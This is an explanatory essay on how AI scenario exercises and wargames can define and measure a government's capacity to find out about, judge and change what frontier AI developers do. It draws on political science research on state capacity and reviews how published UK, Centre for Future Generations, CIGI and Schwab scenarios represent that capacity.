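# Measuring Government Capacity to Regulate AI in Scenario Exercises

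## What government capacity to regulate AI means in a scenario

Regulatory capacity is a government's ability to find out what AI developers are doing, judge it and change it. People who write scenarios about advanced AI, or run wargames on them, have to make assumptions about this capacity. For example, the course of a story about a dangerous model depends on whether officials can examine the model and order its withdrawal or only learn about it from the news. Scenario writers often just label the government a "strong" or "weak" regulator. Since 2023, governments have built institutions for this work, and sometimes dismantled them, so such labels can now be checked against what governments have done.

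The companies that matter most here are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

### Scenarios, axes, variables and values

A scenario is an account of one way the future could go, detailed enough that people can test a plan against it. In a scenario exercise, people compare several scenarios. In a wargame or tabletop exercise, participants also play the governments and companies in the story and make decisions as it unfolds.

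A forecaster gives a probability to a dated outcome, such as a 30 per cent chance that the UK Parliament will let officials demand access to unreleased models by the end of 2027, and can be judged against what happens. A scenario writer instead supposes that Parliament has done so and asks what follows. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five futures for stress-testing policy, gives no likelihoods. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, considered adding them to *Advanced AI Possible Futures* but decided against it, preferring that policymakers think through each future and the decisions leading there. Because scenarios like these can't turn out wrong in the way a forecast can, readers have to judge them on other grounds, such as whether each future is internally consistent and whether two readers would picture the same world.

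A scenario variable is a feature of the future that an exercise allows to differ between scenarios, and a scenario value is its level in one of them. An axis is a variable that ranges between two described extremes. The Government Office for Science uses six axes, each scored from 1 to 5: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. On global cooperation, 1 means that rivalry over AI brings fragmentation and conflict, and 5 means that nations still compete but agree on shared governance standards. The Slow Burn scenario sets capability at 1, security at 4 and global cooperation at 3. These numbers are hard to interpret without the descriptions, since even a 1 on capability stands for systems well beyond those of 2026.

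The Centre for Future Generations used binary variables instead. Its team listed 25 candidates and kept the nine that seemed most causally independent of one another. Each variable is 1 if a stated condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

Each two-valued variable added to a scenario exercise doubles the number of possible worlds, which gives designers a reason to combine everything about governments into a single variable. The first edition of the UK scenarios, drawn up in 2023, used five axes with two ends each, giving 32 possible worlds. The team removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the final five. The Centre for Future Generations used nine two-valued variables, giving 512 worlds, and narrowed these down by looking at pairs and triplets of values. For example, it excluded any world with an escalating US-China AI race but no automated AI research, because it thought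 AI would probably not become such an urgent security priority without the gains from automation.

The UK scenarios leave out UK government policy so that departments can test their own policies in them. An official who tests a proposed AI law this way must therefore supply their own assumption about whether the state could carry it out.

### Finding out, judging and changing

In a scenario, government capacity to regulate AI means officials' ability to find out what a developer has built, judge how dangerous it is, and change what the developer does. Suppose a frontier developer has trained a model that can break into well-defended computer networks. Officials might learn this by testing the model before release, from a report the law requires, or from a worried employee. To judge whether the developer's account of the danger is right, they need staff who can run the tests themselves and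 a settled view of how much risk is too much. They also need a way to change what the developer does, such as an order to hold back the release or a government contract the company wants to keep. Political scientists define state capacity more broadly, but this definition is enough to follow a scenario about a frontier model step by step.

Failure at one step can make capacity at another less useful. Skilled testers can do little without access to the model, and officials with the power to ban models will struggle to use it well if they can't tell which ones to ban.

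The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) gives a real case to try this on. The committee listed ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, and they sort fairly well under the three steps:

- **Finding out:** no statutory power to get access to models, no mandatory incident reporting, no required safety evidence before release, and too little protection for whistleblowers.
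- **Judging:** no definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds, and no independent verification of companies' safety claims.
- **Changing:** no power to restrict or halt deployment, too few controls on training and on use inside the company, weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, and inadequate liability and redress.

Only two of the UK's "ten critical gaps" fall under judging, and neither concerns the skill of the government's testers, whom the committee praises. A reader who saw only the total would miss this.

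### Four institutions

Four bodies come up again and again in this subject.

The UK AI Security Institute (the "UK institute"), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, says it exists to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". Its American counterpart (the "US centre") is part of the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates their systems for national security risks. Both are safety institutes, meaning state bodies that test advanced AI models, usually without any power to punish.

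The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *European AI Office*, the office can evaluate models, request information and measures from their providers, and apply sanctions. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, reviews many public-facing generative AI services before they launch.

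### Willingness, strict rules and state power

The easiest thing to mistake for capacity is a government's willingness to regulate, because ministers talk about it constantly. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the country's voluntary testing system but declined to rule out legislation. A scenario writer who raised the UK's score because of that remark would be scoring an intention, since the remark gave the UK institute no new power to demand anything from companies. The same mistake can also make a score too low, because a hands-off government may still have good testers and unused powers that a successor could use immediately. Willingness deserves its own variable because a crisis can change it in a week, while hiring testers or passing a law generally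 takes much longer.

Strict rules are also a misleading sign of capacity when the regulator cannot enforce them. The AI Act's binding obligations for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. But the Commission, their main enforcer, could not investigate breaches, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Having these powers does not guarantee enforcement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain judged the EU AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) acknowledges that effective enforcement also depends on member states giving their national authorities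 adequate resources.

A powerful state may not be a capable regulator, as the United States illustrates. Its government has shown that it can have powerful AI models withdrawn from service by dictate, according to a white paper described in the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). But it may struggle to know which models to withdraw. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, described a US centre that had no permanent leader, had roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had stopped publishing its research. President Trump had asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", and the administration had not explained how it would monitor the result.

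That last judgement calls for some caution, because the US centre also leads a taskforce on national security testing. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Those agencies probably have some testing skill that the public can't see, and a centre that has stopped publishing may still be testing. Anyone considering a low value for judging for the United States should first look for testing skill outside the centre.

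### Why "strong governance" is too vague

A lawyer and an engineer could read the same documents, agree on every fact in them, and still code the UK differently for a scenario exercise as of November 2026. The UK institute is very good at testing models but has no legal right to demand them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, reported in July 2026 that the UK had world-class technical capacity that still relied on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The lawyer looks for powers, finds none, and writes "weak", while the engineer looks for testing skill and writes "strong".

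The lawyer rates the European Union "strong" because its regulator can demand information and impose fines, while the engineer rates it "weak" after reading Pour Demain's doubts about the regulator's staff and budget. They have ranked the UK and the EU in opposite orders, even though they agree on what both governments have done.

This causes problems once a game begins. Suppose the facilitator has told the players that their government has "strong governance", and the team playing a frontier developer refuses to hand over its new model before launch. If the label means legal authority, as the lawyer assumed, officials can compel the company to hand over the model and delay the launch. If it means technical expertise, as the engineer assumed, they have an excellent laboratory but no way to get the model into it. Or suppose the developer hands the model over and insists that it is safe. The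 engineer's government can check that claim, but the lawyer's may have to accept it or block the release without evidence. The facilitator can't rule on either move from the label alone.

Rating both governments "medium" doesn't work either. The exercise would then treat them as interchangeable, although one would fail when a company refused to cooperate and the other when a company's safety claims needed checking.

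### What makes a variable usable

For the lawyer and the engineer to have to give the same answer, the variable needs to specify a named institution, an observable quantity, a date and a threshold. The values below show the difference. Their numbers are illustrative, and an exercise would choose its own.

| Step | Vague value | Usable value |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out | "Good visibility" | During 2027 the UK institute tests at least four in five of the flagship models that a listed group of developers releases, each at least two weeks before release |
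| Judging | "Expert regulator" | By 31 December 2027 the EU AI Office has completed its own safety evaluations of at least five general-purpose models |
| Changing | "Can stop dangerous models" | On 31 December 2027 the US Commerce Department has a statutory power to order a model off the market within seven days |

Some existing variables come close to this standard. The Centre for Future Generations scores its "Multilateral AI Safety Agreement" variable as 1 only if at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, set up a binding framework that restricts the development of models above a certain threshold. At the top of the UK scenarios' cooperation axis, "nations agree on shared AI governance standards", but the wording doesn't specify how many nations must agree or whether the standards are binding. It is adequate for setting the mood of a story, but too vague for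 two people in 2030 to determine whether the world had reached that point.

Exact wording also makes mistakes visible. The Centre for Future Generations' list of variables defines a narrow American lead over China as less than one year, but a later passage about the combinations the team discarded describes it as a lead of at least one year. Readers could not have caught this mistake if the variable had been described only as a "narrow lead".

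Thresholds hide partial progress. If a variable switches from 0 to 1 at 20 signatories, a treaty with 19 scores 0, the same as no treaty. Using several levels can reduce this problem. A variable for pre-release access (a government's ability to test a model before the public can use it) might run from no access, through voluntary agreements with some developers, to a statutory right covering all of them. Choosing what to measure is harder, because a legal power and an order that a company has obeyed are different kinds of evidence, and an exercise should state which one it is counting.

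The exact date of a scenario can matter. For example, the European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act until 2 August 2026.

Even naming the institution takes care, because governments keep reorganizing these bodies. The US centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The UK institute kept its name in 2026, but in July the Prime Minister divided the functions of its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, among other departments and gave responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). A well-made variable therefore specifies the institution "or its successor",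 and whoever scores it has to check whether the staff, the agreements with companies and any legal powers moved with the name.

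## How political science measures state capacity

Most political scientists use "state capacity" to mean a government's ability to carry out its own decisions, but they have long disagreed about which abilities the term covers and whether anyone can measure them. The lawyer and the engineer who ranked the UK and the EU in opposite orders had a similar disagreement, because one counted what officials are allowed to do and the other counted what they are able to do.

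### Authority and reach

In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take "without routine, institutionalised negotiation with civil society groups". Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to penetrate society and carry out decisions throughout its territory. Mann gives the example of Lewis Carroll's Queen of Hearts, whom he calls the Red Queen. She can have anyone nearby beheaded on a whim, but people out of her sight are fairly safe. Many ancient emperors similarly had unlimited authority in principle but little control over distant villages. Modern democracies have weak despotic power and strong infrastructural power. Their leaders can't kill or expropriate opponents, but they can tax nearly everyone's income at source, which Mann says no state could do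 before about 1850.

For an AI regulator, despotic power is the ability to stop a company without its agreement, and infrastructural power is the ability to see and influence what happens inside it. The American government used despotic power when it forced a company to withdraw AI models, but it would need infrastructural power to confirm that nobody in the company was still running them. Mann calls a state with high despotic and low infrastructural power "imperial". The AI equivalent would be a government that can ban any model but has to rely on the developer's account of what each model does.

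The two powers don't necessarily rise together. Mann suspected that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union gave up some reach in exchange for despotic power, since neither mobilized its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did. Claims about China's reach inside its AI companies therefore need evidence beyond its political system.

Mann also argued that states can keep almost no technique of infrastructural power to themselves for good. Officials in Mesopotamia developed writing to keep accounts, and traders and small cities later used simpler scripts to build power that rivalled the empires'. In the other direction, the Soviet state's accounting and surveillance resembled methods that Western companies had pioneered. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities will probably spread between governments and companies in the same way. Companies will probably soon catch up with a government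 that invents a good test, and a government without one may be able to borrow a company's.

### Whose goals a regulator pursues

A state with great reach may still serve outside interests. Skocpol, in *Bringing the State Back In* (1985), uses "state autonomy" for cases where officials form and pursue goals that don't simply reflect the demands of social groups. This autonomy "can come and go", as Skocpol's work with Kenneth Finegold on the US Department of Agriculture shows. After the First World War the department was an unusually strong part of a weak national government, with its own experts and experience of planning. In the 1930s those experts designed farm programmes that went beyond what the farm lobbies had asked for. But the programmes also strengthened one of those lobbies, the American Farm Bureau Federation, which became the dominant influence on farm policy after 1936.

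This is an example of capture, in which an interest group comes to steer the officials who are supposed to regulate it. Capture can happen to a competent agency, and here the agency's success helped cause it. Someone scoring an AI regulator should ask whether it has ever pursued a goal that the leading developers opposed. A safety institute that gets its models through voluntary agreements with developers has a reason to avoid such goals, however good its staff.

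Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, proposes judging a bureaucracy by its capacity and autonomy. Capacity consists of resources and the professionalism of the staff. An agency has more autonomy when politicians give it fewer and more general instructions for its task, and they can take that autonomy away by adding detailed ones.

Fukuyama expects the quality of government to rise with officials' autonomy up to a point and then fall. With too little autonomy, officials follow detailed rules and can't use their judgement. With too much, they start choosing the country's goals, as the military did in Germany before the First World War and in Japan before the Second. The best degree of autonomy depends on capacity, because trained professionals can use discretion well, while incompetent political appointees need strict rules.

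Katherine Bersch and Fukuyama later tested this theory in Brazil. For *Calibrating autonomy* (2025), they surveyed more than 3,200 public-sector workers and divided autonomy into independence and discretion. According to *Two Faces of Autonomy*, a summary from the Stanford research centre CDDRL, the findings are a reason not to adjust many agencies' autonomy at once without considering what each can do.

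A practical test of an AI regulator's autonomy is whether it can publish an unwelcome finding. *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2024) treats autonomy as independence of both will and action, and a regulator could lack either. If its testers know only what the developer tells them about a model, they may never form an independent view. If they do form one, a minister may block the report, or they may withhold it for fear that the company will stop sharing models. An observer would see only that nothing was published in each case, so the US centre's decision to stop publishing research isn't enough to show who, if anyone, is constraining it.

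### How reputation adds to a legal power

Carpenter (2010), in *Reputation and Power*, traces how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) became what the book's publisher calls the world's most powerful regulatory agency. Part of the explanation is that no company can lawfully market a prescription drug in the United States until the FDA has declared it safe and effective for its intended uses. Most regulators can act only once a product is on sale, by seizing it or fining the maker. In a 2007 draft of the book's introduction, Carpenter argues that the FDA's veto gives it great influence over clinical research, advertising and medical practice, even though it has fewer resources than most other government agencies. Its influence extends abroad because companies everywhere want to enter the US drug market, which is the most profitable.

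Reputation explains the rest. The public came to see the FDA as a protector of patients and a careful judge of science, while drug companies came to fear it. The chapter titles of Carpenter's published book, as listed in the Wellcome Collection's catalogue, indicate that this reputation crystallized in 1961–66. Shortly before, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in countries that allowed it. A company that expects reviewers like Kelsey to spot a weak trial has a reason to run a better one before it applies, so the agency changes the company's behaviour without issuing an order. A politician who tries to overrule such an agency also risks looking careless about patients' safety.

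*Drug Kingpin*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, admired the history but found it less helpful on why regulators act as they do. The account is also hard to apply to AI. Because the FDA has both a veto and a reputation, its history can't show how much a reputation would achieve alone. The UK institute has a good reputation for testing but no veto. The EU AI Office has legal powers, but it hasn't had the main ones long enough to become known for using them. One useful sign that either was approaching the FDA's position would be developers fixing flaws before handing over a model because they expected the testers to find them.

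### Capacity as a causal effect

*State Capacity as Power* (Lindvall and Teorell, 2016) defines state capacity as the strength of the causal relationship between a government's policies and the outcomes it intends. It builds on Robert Dahl's definition of power, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Suppose officials ask a developer to postpone a launch and it does. If the company would have postponed anyway because of a chip shortage, the delay is not evidence of state capacity.

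Nobody can observe what a company would have done without a government's request, so Lindvall and Teorell conclude that state capacity cannot be measured, even in principle. They recommend measuring the resources behind it instead: revenue, the skills of officials, and information. They accept that a government may use these resources badly, but they think the usual alternative, inferring capacity from results, is worse because it becomes circular once researchers use capacity to explain those results. Fukuyama also rejects outcome measures, because results depend on much besides the government. Pupils' test scores, for example, reflect their families and friends as well as their schools. A year without an AI disaster might likewise reflect luck or companies' caution.

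Resources matter because they make a government's instruments work. Lindvall and Teorell group the instruments into sticks, carrots and sermons, meaning coercion, incentives and persuasion. In their notation, a stick succeeds when

$$u(y) > u(\sim y) - u(\text{punishment})$$

Here *y* is what the government wants, such as submitting a model for testing, ~*y* is refusing, and *u* is the value that the company attaches to each; the last term is the cost of being punished. Suppose that launching without a test is worth 100 million euros more to a developer than submitting the model, and that the fine for launching untested is 300 million. If punishment is certain, the company submits. But if the regulator catches only one offender in five, the expected fine is 60 million, and a company that cares only about money launches. Raising the detection rate to one in two makes the expected fine 150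 million, so the company submits. The original formula doesn't include the detection rate, but Lindvall and Teorell do argue that coercion fails where the state can't tell who has complied.

This is also why they would multiply scores for resources instead of averaging them. A regulator that scores 0.9 for money, 0.9 for skills and 0.1 for information has a higher average than one that scores 0.5 for all three (0.63 against 0.5), but a lower product (0.08 against 0.125). The lower score reflects the fact that money and skills are of little use to officials who don't know what is going on.

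### Estimating a quantity nobody can observe

Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, are more optimistic about measuring capacity. They began with three theoretical dimensions: extractive capacity (raising revenue), coercive capacity (keeping order and defending territory) and administrative capacity (developing policy, delivering services and regulating commerce). They then collected 21 indicators for the years 1960 to 2015, including tax revenue as a share of GDP, the frequency of censuses, military spending and experts' ratings of the bureaucracy. Each indicator is an imperfect trace of something hidden, much as a pupil's marks in several exams are traces of ability. Their measurement equation is

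$$x_{kit} = c_k + \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_{kj}\, y_{jit} + \varepsilon_{ki}$$

- $x_{kit}$ is the observed value of indicator *k* for country *i* in year *t*.
- $c_k$ is the indicator's baseline, the value to expect when every hidden dimension is at zero.
- $J$ is the number of hidden dimensions, and $y_{jit}$ is the country's level on dimension *j* that year.
- $\lambda_{kj}$ is the amount by which indicator *k* changes when dimension *j* rises by one unit.
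- $\varepsilon_{ki}$ is the error, which covers everything else that affects the indicator.

An example with invented numbers and one hidden dimension shows how the estimate works. Suppose a rating of the bureaucracy has a baseline of 5 and a λ of 2, while tax revenue as a percentage of GDP has a baseline of 20 and a λ of 5. A country has a rating of 8 and collects 22 per cent of GDP in tax. The rating alone implies a hidden level of (8 − 5) / 2 = 1.5, and the tax figure alone implies (22 − 20) / 5 = 0.4.

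The model's estimate falls between the two, with more weight on the more informative indicator. If the errors are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 for the rating and 5 for the tax figure, each indicator's weight is λ² divided by its squared standard deviation. The weights are then 4 for the rating and 1 for the tax figure, so the estimate is (4 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.4) / 5 = 1.28. Hanson and Sigman also assume in advance that hidden levels cluster around zero. This prior acts like one more observation, with a value of 0 and a weight of 1, and lowers the estimate to 6.4 / 6, or about 1.07.

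In the real model, the baselines and λs are also unknown. A computer simulation tries many combinations of the unknowns, most often those that best fit the data and the prior assumptions. It produces an estimate for each country and year, with a margin of uncertainty.

Hanson and Sigman ran the model with one, two and three hidden dimensions, and only the one-dimensional version converged reliably. They therefore publish a single score, called Capacity, rather than separate scores for extraction, coercion and administration. They take this result as a sign that the three develop together and support one another, but it could also mean that the available indicators are too imprecise to distinguish them. Lindvall and Teorell had already called the threefold division a category mistake, arguing that coercion is an instrument, administrative skill is a resource, and extraction is a way of getting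 more resources.

The single Capacity score does pass some demanding checks. In one experiment, researchers mailed letters to undeliverable addresses in 159 countries and counted how many came back. After controlling for national income, the share returned was about 21 percentage points higher for each additional point of Capacity, on a scale from about −2.3 to 3.

State capacity also correlates strongly with statistical capacity (0.83) and bureaucratic quality (0.81), but its correlation with the number of police officers per person is only 0.03. Hanson and Sigman suggest that weak rulers may hire more police because they are weak, and that organization and technology may matter more than numbers. Headcount may likewise be a poor measure of an AI regulator's capacity.

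### Whether a national score predicts AI regulation

A scenario writer would have difficulty using a country's Capacity score as its value for AI regulation, because the scores are old and none of the 21 indicators behind them concerns AI. The copy of the *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index* that QoG, a Swedish research institute, downloaded in November 2025 still ends in 2015.

States are good at some things and bad at others, a deeper problem that newer data would not fix. Skocpol quotes Stephen Krasner's observation that a state may build an efficient transport network but be unable to change its medical system. For this reason, Fukuyama wanted separate data for every major agency. He pointed to work on more than 300 federal agencies in Brazil, where a national average hides "islands of excellence".

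Assessing a frontier model also differs from the work that national scores measure. A tax office can compare a worker's return with the employer's records, but an AI regulator may have no comparable second source, and the developer may understand the model far better than any official does. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a regulator can require transparency and still be unable to tell whether a system is transparent. Mann noticed decades earlier that capitalist democracies are strong in relation to individuals and weak groups but feeble in relation to dominant ones. A high score earned by taxing households may therefore be weak evidence of a state's strength against a frontier developer.

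A government's ability to assess a frontier model would be a new indicator in the measurement equation, with an unknown λ. If its λ is small and its error large, as seems true of police numbers, the national score will predict that ability poorly.

The score is least helpful for the comparisons that AI scenarios need most. It clearly separates Somalia from Singapore, but the United States and the UK probably differ much less on it, since both are rich countries with established bureaucracies. Yet their safety institutes differ a great deal. The US centre had a far smaller budget than its British counterpart, and this can't be because the American state is unable to raise money. Hanson and Sigman similarly argue that among high-capacity states, the amount of tax collected reflects a policy choice.

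National scores also leave out what companies do. Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on Measuring Governance* (2013) reported that several scholars criticized Fukuyama for focusing on governments and ignoring governance by private actors. This matters for AI because a state with few testers of its own might still learn a lot from developers' internal tests or from independent laboratories, if it could check their results.

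However, there is a good argument that general administrative quality matters most in a crisis, when there is no time to build it. A government that discovers it needs an AI regulator has to recruit and pay specialists, write contracts, protect secrets and defend its decisions in court. A state that already does these things well can probably do them sooner for AI. Hanson and Sigman say that significant strength in one dimension of state capacity likely requires at least some strength in the others. Skocpol says that the flow of skilled graduates into government depends on long-standing relations between universities, the state and private employers, which are hard to change once established.

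The argument makes a national score a reasonable guide to how long a government would need to build a specialist body after deciding to, but the score is still a poor guide to whether the government has one now. The US Department of Agriculture, for example, became strong inside a weak state, although it had years of planning experience to draw on when the New Deal began. Researchers could test the claim about speed by recording how many months each government took from announcing a safety institute to completing its first test of a frontier model, and comparing that with its Capacity score. They would have to separate capacity from wealth, which would be difficult because the score's correlation with the logarithm of GDP per person is 0.79, and a rich government can hire engineers quickly even if its bureaucracy is mediocre.

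## How published AI scenarios represent government capacity

A national score is a poor guide to whether a government can regulate AI, so scenario writers have to set a value for that capacity themselves. Most published AI scenarios include such a value, but the writers rarely list it among their variables, so readers have to look for it in the stories.

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) contains the first UK set, which the office drew up in 2023 and updated in June 2026. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* tells five stories, each with two endings. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe futures that about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives discussed at a workshop in Ottawa in March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held the workshop with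 the government's Privy Council Office. Schwab (2025), in *AGI Policy Readiness by 2027*, asks whether governments will keep up with progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks.

| Exercise | What varies between futures | Where government capacity appears |
|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, first set | Five axes | Absent for the UK on purpose; a background assumption for other authorities |
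| Government Office for Science, 2026 set | Six axes | The same, with more detail on the United States |
| Centre for Future Generations | Nine yes-or-no parameters | Mostly a consequence of events |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | AI capability, controllability and number of leading developers | On a list of variables that the authors left out or assumed |
| Schwab | Three patterns of government response | Part of the outcome that the model estimates |

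### How morphological analysis works

The UK office and the Centre for Future Generations both used morphological analysis, a method of combining several variables and removing the combinations that make no sense. It has four steps:

1. Choose the variables and give each a few possible values.
2. List every combination of values.
3. Compare the values in pairs, and delete every combination that contains an incompatible pair.
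4. Choose or group the survivors, and write a story for each.

The Centre for Future Generations narrowed its 512 combinations mostly by comparing pairs of values. Any pair occurs in a quarter of the combinations, so ruling out a US-China race without automated AI research removed 128. The team also ruled out worlds with neither automated research nor a reliable way to align advanced AI with its developers' goals. That pair also occurs in 128 combinations, but the first rule had already removed 64 of them, so the two rules together leave 320.

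The team removed the worlds without reliable alignment because alignment seemed less critical where AI couldn't greatly speed up its own development. Scenario writers can therefore leave out a possible future because they find it less useful, and the Centre for Future Generations acknowledges that such judgements depend on who makes them.

A capacity variable would enter at the first step. Suppose an exercise has three variables. AI progress is slow or fast, and the best models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are secret or public. The government can only give advice, can test models before release, or can test them and also take them out of use. This gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 possible worlds. Public weights are incompatible with a power to take models out of use, because nobody can recall every copy. Removing the two worlds that combine them leaves ten. The worlds with fast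 progress and a government that can only give advice are consistent and may be the most useful for testing policy, though a designer might want to delete them because they are so alarming.

The Centre for Future Generations might still have rejected a variable for government capacity. Capacity would change important decisions, as the team required. But it does badly on the team's test of causal independence, because good testers make a treaty easier to verify and a crisis can persuade a government to hire them. The team set aside public backlash partly for a similar reason, since backlash affects the chance of a treaty. One solution would be to define the variable as a government's capacity on the day the story begins, before later events can affect it.

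### Values hidden in the stories

Some scenarios describe government capacity even though it is not one of their variables. In the first UK set, the Government Office for Science describes an AI "Wild West" in which the "volume of different AI systems is a problem for authorities". This implies low capacity, but it is unclear whether the authorities are short of staff, powers or information. The 2026 set includes Open Frontier, in which Chinese systems dominate most markets outside the US and Europe. Western regulatory frameworks carry "little weight over leading Chinese systems" in this scenario, which means low capacity to change what developers do.

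Take-Off, the 2026 scenario with the fastest progress, even specifies the UK's access to leading AI systems. The US government gets these systems first. Its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which include the UK, get limited access several months later, and the public gets access several months after that. British officials would therefore have access before public release, but on terms set by the US. Anyone using Take-Off to test a UK law on access to models would have to decide whether the law could change those terms.

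In the stories from the Centre for Future Generations, public agencies tend to gain capacity after something has gone wrong. In one ending, the EU responds to AI-enabled cyberattacks by turning ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, into a "supranational cyber police force with emergency intervention powers". In another, countries sign a licensing treaty and expand the International Atomic Energy Agency to enforce it because there is little time to set up a new body. Neither story explains where the new AI specialists come from.

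The Diplomacy scenario contains a less obvious jump. Around the start of 2027, a leading developer voluntarily gives its new model to the US centre, which urges a delay, and the company agrees. In September the centre "grants conditional approval for the staged release". The centre could only make requests in January but now seems to have a veto, and the story does not explain how it got one. A company could legally launch without the centre's approval if that approval is only advice, but not if it has legal force.

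Another ending, Silicon Blackmail, shows how legal powers can fail. The European Commission introduces surprise audits and steeper penalties, and two American AI companies suspend their European operations. The others later threaten to leave, and European businesses have few alternatives. The Commission can investigate and punish, but it has trouble changing the companies' behaviour because Europe's economy depends on their products.

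Cass-Beggs and da Mota come closest to acknowledging that their scenarios leave out government capacity. Their three variables have five, two and three values, giving 30 combinations. They list other variables that they mostly left out or "implicitly assumed", including "public administration capacity". Their example is officials' ability to understand the latest AI developments, which mainly involves judging.

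Leaving out government capacity matters when the paper recommends policies. In one of its scenarios, Precarious Precipice, advanced AI might suddenly reach human level or beyond. The paper's recommendations for this scenario include that governments "monitor, verify and control AI research" to prevent the jump. Whether governments could do this depends on their capacity. Adding just two levels of capacity would have raised the number of combinations from 30 to 60, and a one-day workshop could hardly have covered that many. The paper does invite readers to try different values.

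### Turning one sentence into three variables

In two of the Government Office for Science's 2026 UK scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, the US government "uses a range of policy levers to exert control over" the leading AI companies without fully owning them. The wording is almost the same in both. A reader can't tell whether those levers would let officials discover a dangerous model, or whether a company would obey an order to withdraw it.

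The sentence could become three yes-or-no variables for 31 December 2030. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Step | The answer is "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Finding out | In 2030, the leading US developers told the Commerce Department about at least nine in ten of their new flagship models within 14 days of first using them internally, according to an independent audit |
| Judging | In 2030, the US centre or its successor completed its own safety tests on at least four in five of those models before release |
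| Changing | Since the start of 2027, federal agencies have ordered developers to delay, restrict or withdraw a flagship model at least once, and developers have obeyed every such order within seven days |

These variables allow eight versions of "policy levers". The UK office could then give Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy different versions, which might suit them better because Augmented Growth scores 5 on global cooperation and Transformation Economy scores 1.

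Under the threshold for changing, a government that never needed to give an order would get a "no", even if companies would have obeyed one. An exercise could reduce this problem by recording the legal power separately or, if it is role-played, by having players test that power.

### Schwab's probabilities

The main question in Schwab's model is whether governments can keep up with AI progress. The model builds on *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid AI progress, and describes three patterns of government response. In Adaptive Governance, governments react quickly after a crisis. In Structural Inertia, institutions are slow and fragmented. In Bifurcated Governance, some regions choose precaution while others compete.

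Schwab uses conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one thing given that another has happened. In general, a calculation of this kind has the form

$$P(K) = \sum_i P(C_i)\,P(K \mid C_i)$$

where *K* means that policy keeps pace with AI, each $C_i$ is one possible path of AI progress, and $P(K \mid C_i)$ is the probability of keeping pace on that path.

As an invented example, suppose that slow, fast and very fast AI progress have probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and that governments' chances of keeping pace are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. Their overall chance of keeping pace is then 0.21 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.38. If better testing raised the chance under fast progress from 0.3 to 0.5, the overall chance would rise to 0.48. Including capacity this way is useful because it shows how much a given improvement matters and on which path.

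The result is only as clear as the definition of "keeping pace", which needs its own threshold. Schwab's three patterns also mix ability with willingness. Inertia is largely about ability, while the split between precaution and competition is largely about willingness. The patterns could overlap, since a cautious region and a competitive one might both respond quickly to a crisis. Anyone assigning the patterns probabilities that add up to 1 would first need rules for classifying a scenario where that happens.

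### An outside uncertainty or a choice

Scenario designers usually vary what their users can't control and leave users to decide the rest. The Government Office for Science leaves UK policy out of its scenarios, an approach it calls "policy off". It accepts that all its futures are difficult as a result, and says it is implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030.

This approach treats the UK's capacity as a choice, and there is a good case for that. Ministers can fund testers and propose new powers, and a scenario that set the result in advance might make them think they had no say. The Centre for Future Generations takes a similar view in *The closing window for AI governance* and urges governments to strengthen their technical expertise, foresight and ability to adapt policy quickly.

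However, *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments need years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and design legal powers. An official who tests a new law against a crisis in 2028 has to assume that most of the people enforcing it will be those the government has already hired or is about to hire.

The answer also depends on who is using the scenario. The Government Office for Science suggests that businesses and local authorities could use its first set of scenarios for planning. These users have no more control over the national government's capacity than over the pace of AI progress. American capacity is likewise an external uncertainty for the UK, which is presumably why the office felt free to describe it.

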